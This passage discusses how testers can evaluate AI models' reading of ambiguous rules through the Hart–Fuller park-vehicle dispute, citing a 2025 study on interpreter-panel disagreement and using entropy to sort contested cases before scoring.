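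But Model B might be following the rule's words, as Gray followed the wills statute. The tester can check by adding a definition under which a vehicle must have a motor. If Model B then lets the cyclist in, the tester should report that it responds to the rule's text and not to its purpose. Marking it as incompetent would be taking sides in the dispute between Hart and Fuller. If Model B still excludes the cyclist, its answer follows neither the words nor the purpose.

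The tester can also tell the model which method of interpretation to use. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied how to reduce disagreement over the rules AI systems have to follow. Each member of a panel of interpreters judged whether responses complied with a rule, using 5,000 scenarios drawn from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules made the panel's judgments more consistent, as did telling the panel how to interpret them. In a contested park case, a model told to follow only the rule's words is wrong to let the purpose affect its answer, and a model told to follow the purpose is wrong to ignore it. The tester can then mark the answer, although lawyers still disagree about which method a court should use.

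He and colleagues measured the panel's disagreement with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers split evenly. For two possible verdicts, with a share q of the panel choosing one of them,

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A panel of ten that splits five to five has an entropy of 1, and one that splits nine to one has an entropy of about 0.47. A tester could use entropy to sort cases before scoring them, then score those close to zero against a fixed answer and the rest with the two measures in the table. The panel should consist of lawyers, or at least include some. Models that learned from the same commentary may agree because they all repeat it, which would give Fuller's truck a low entropy even though lawyers have argued about it since 1958.
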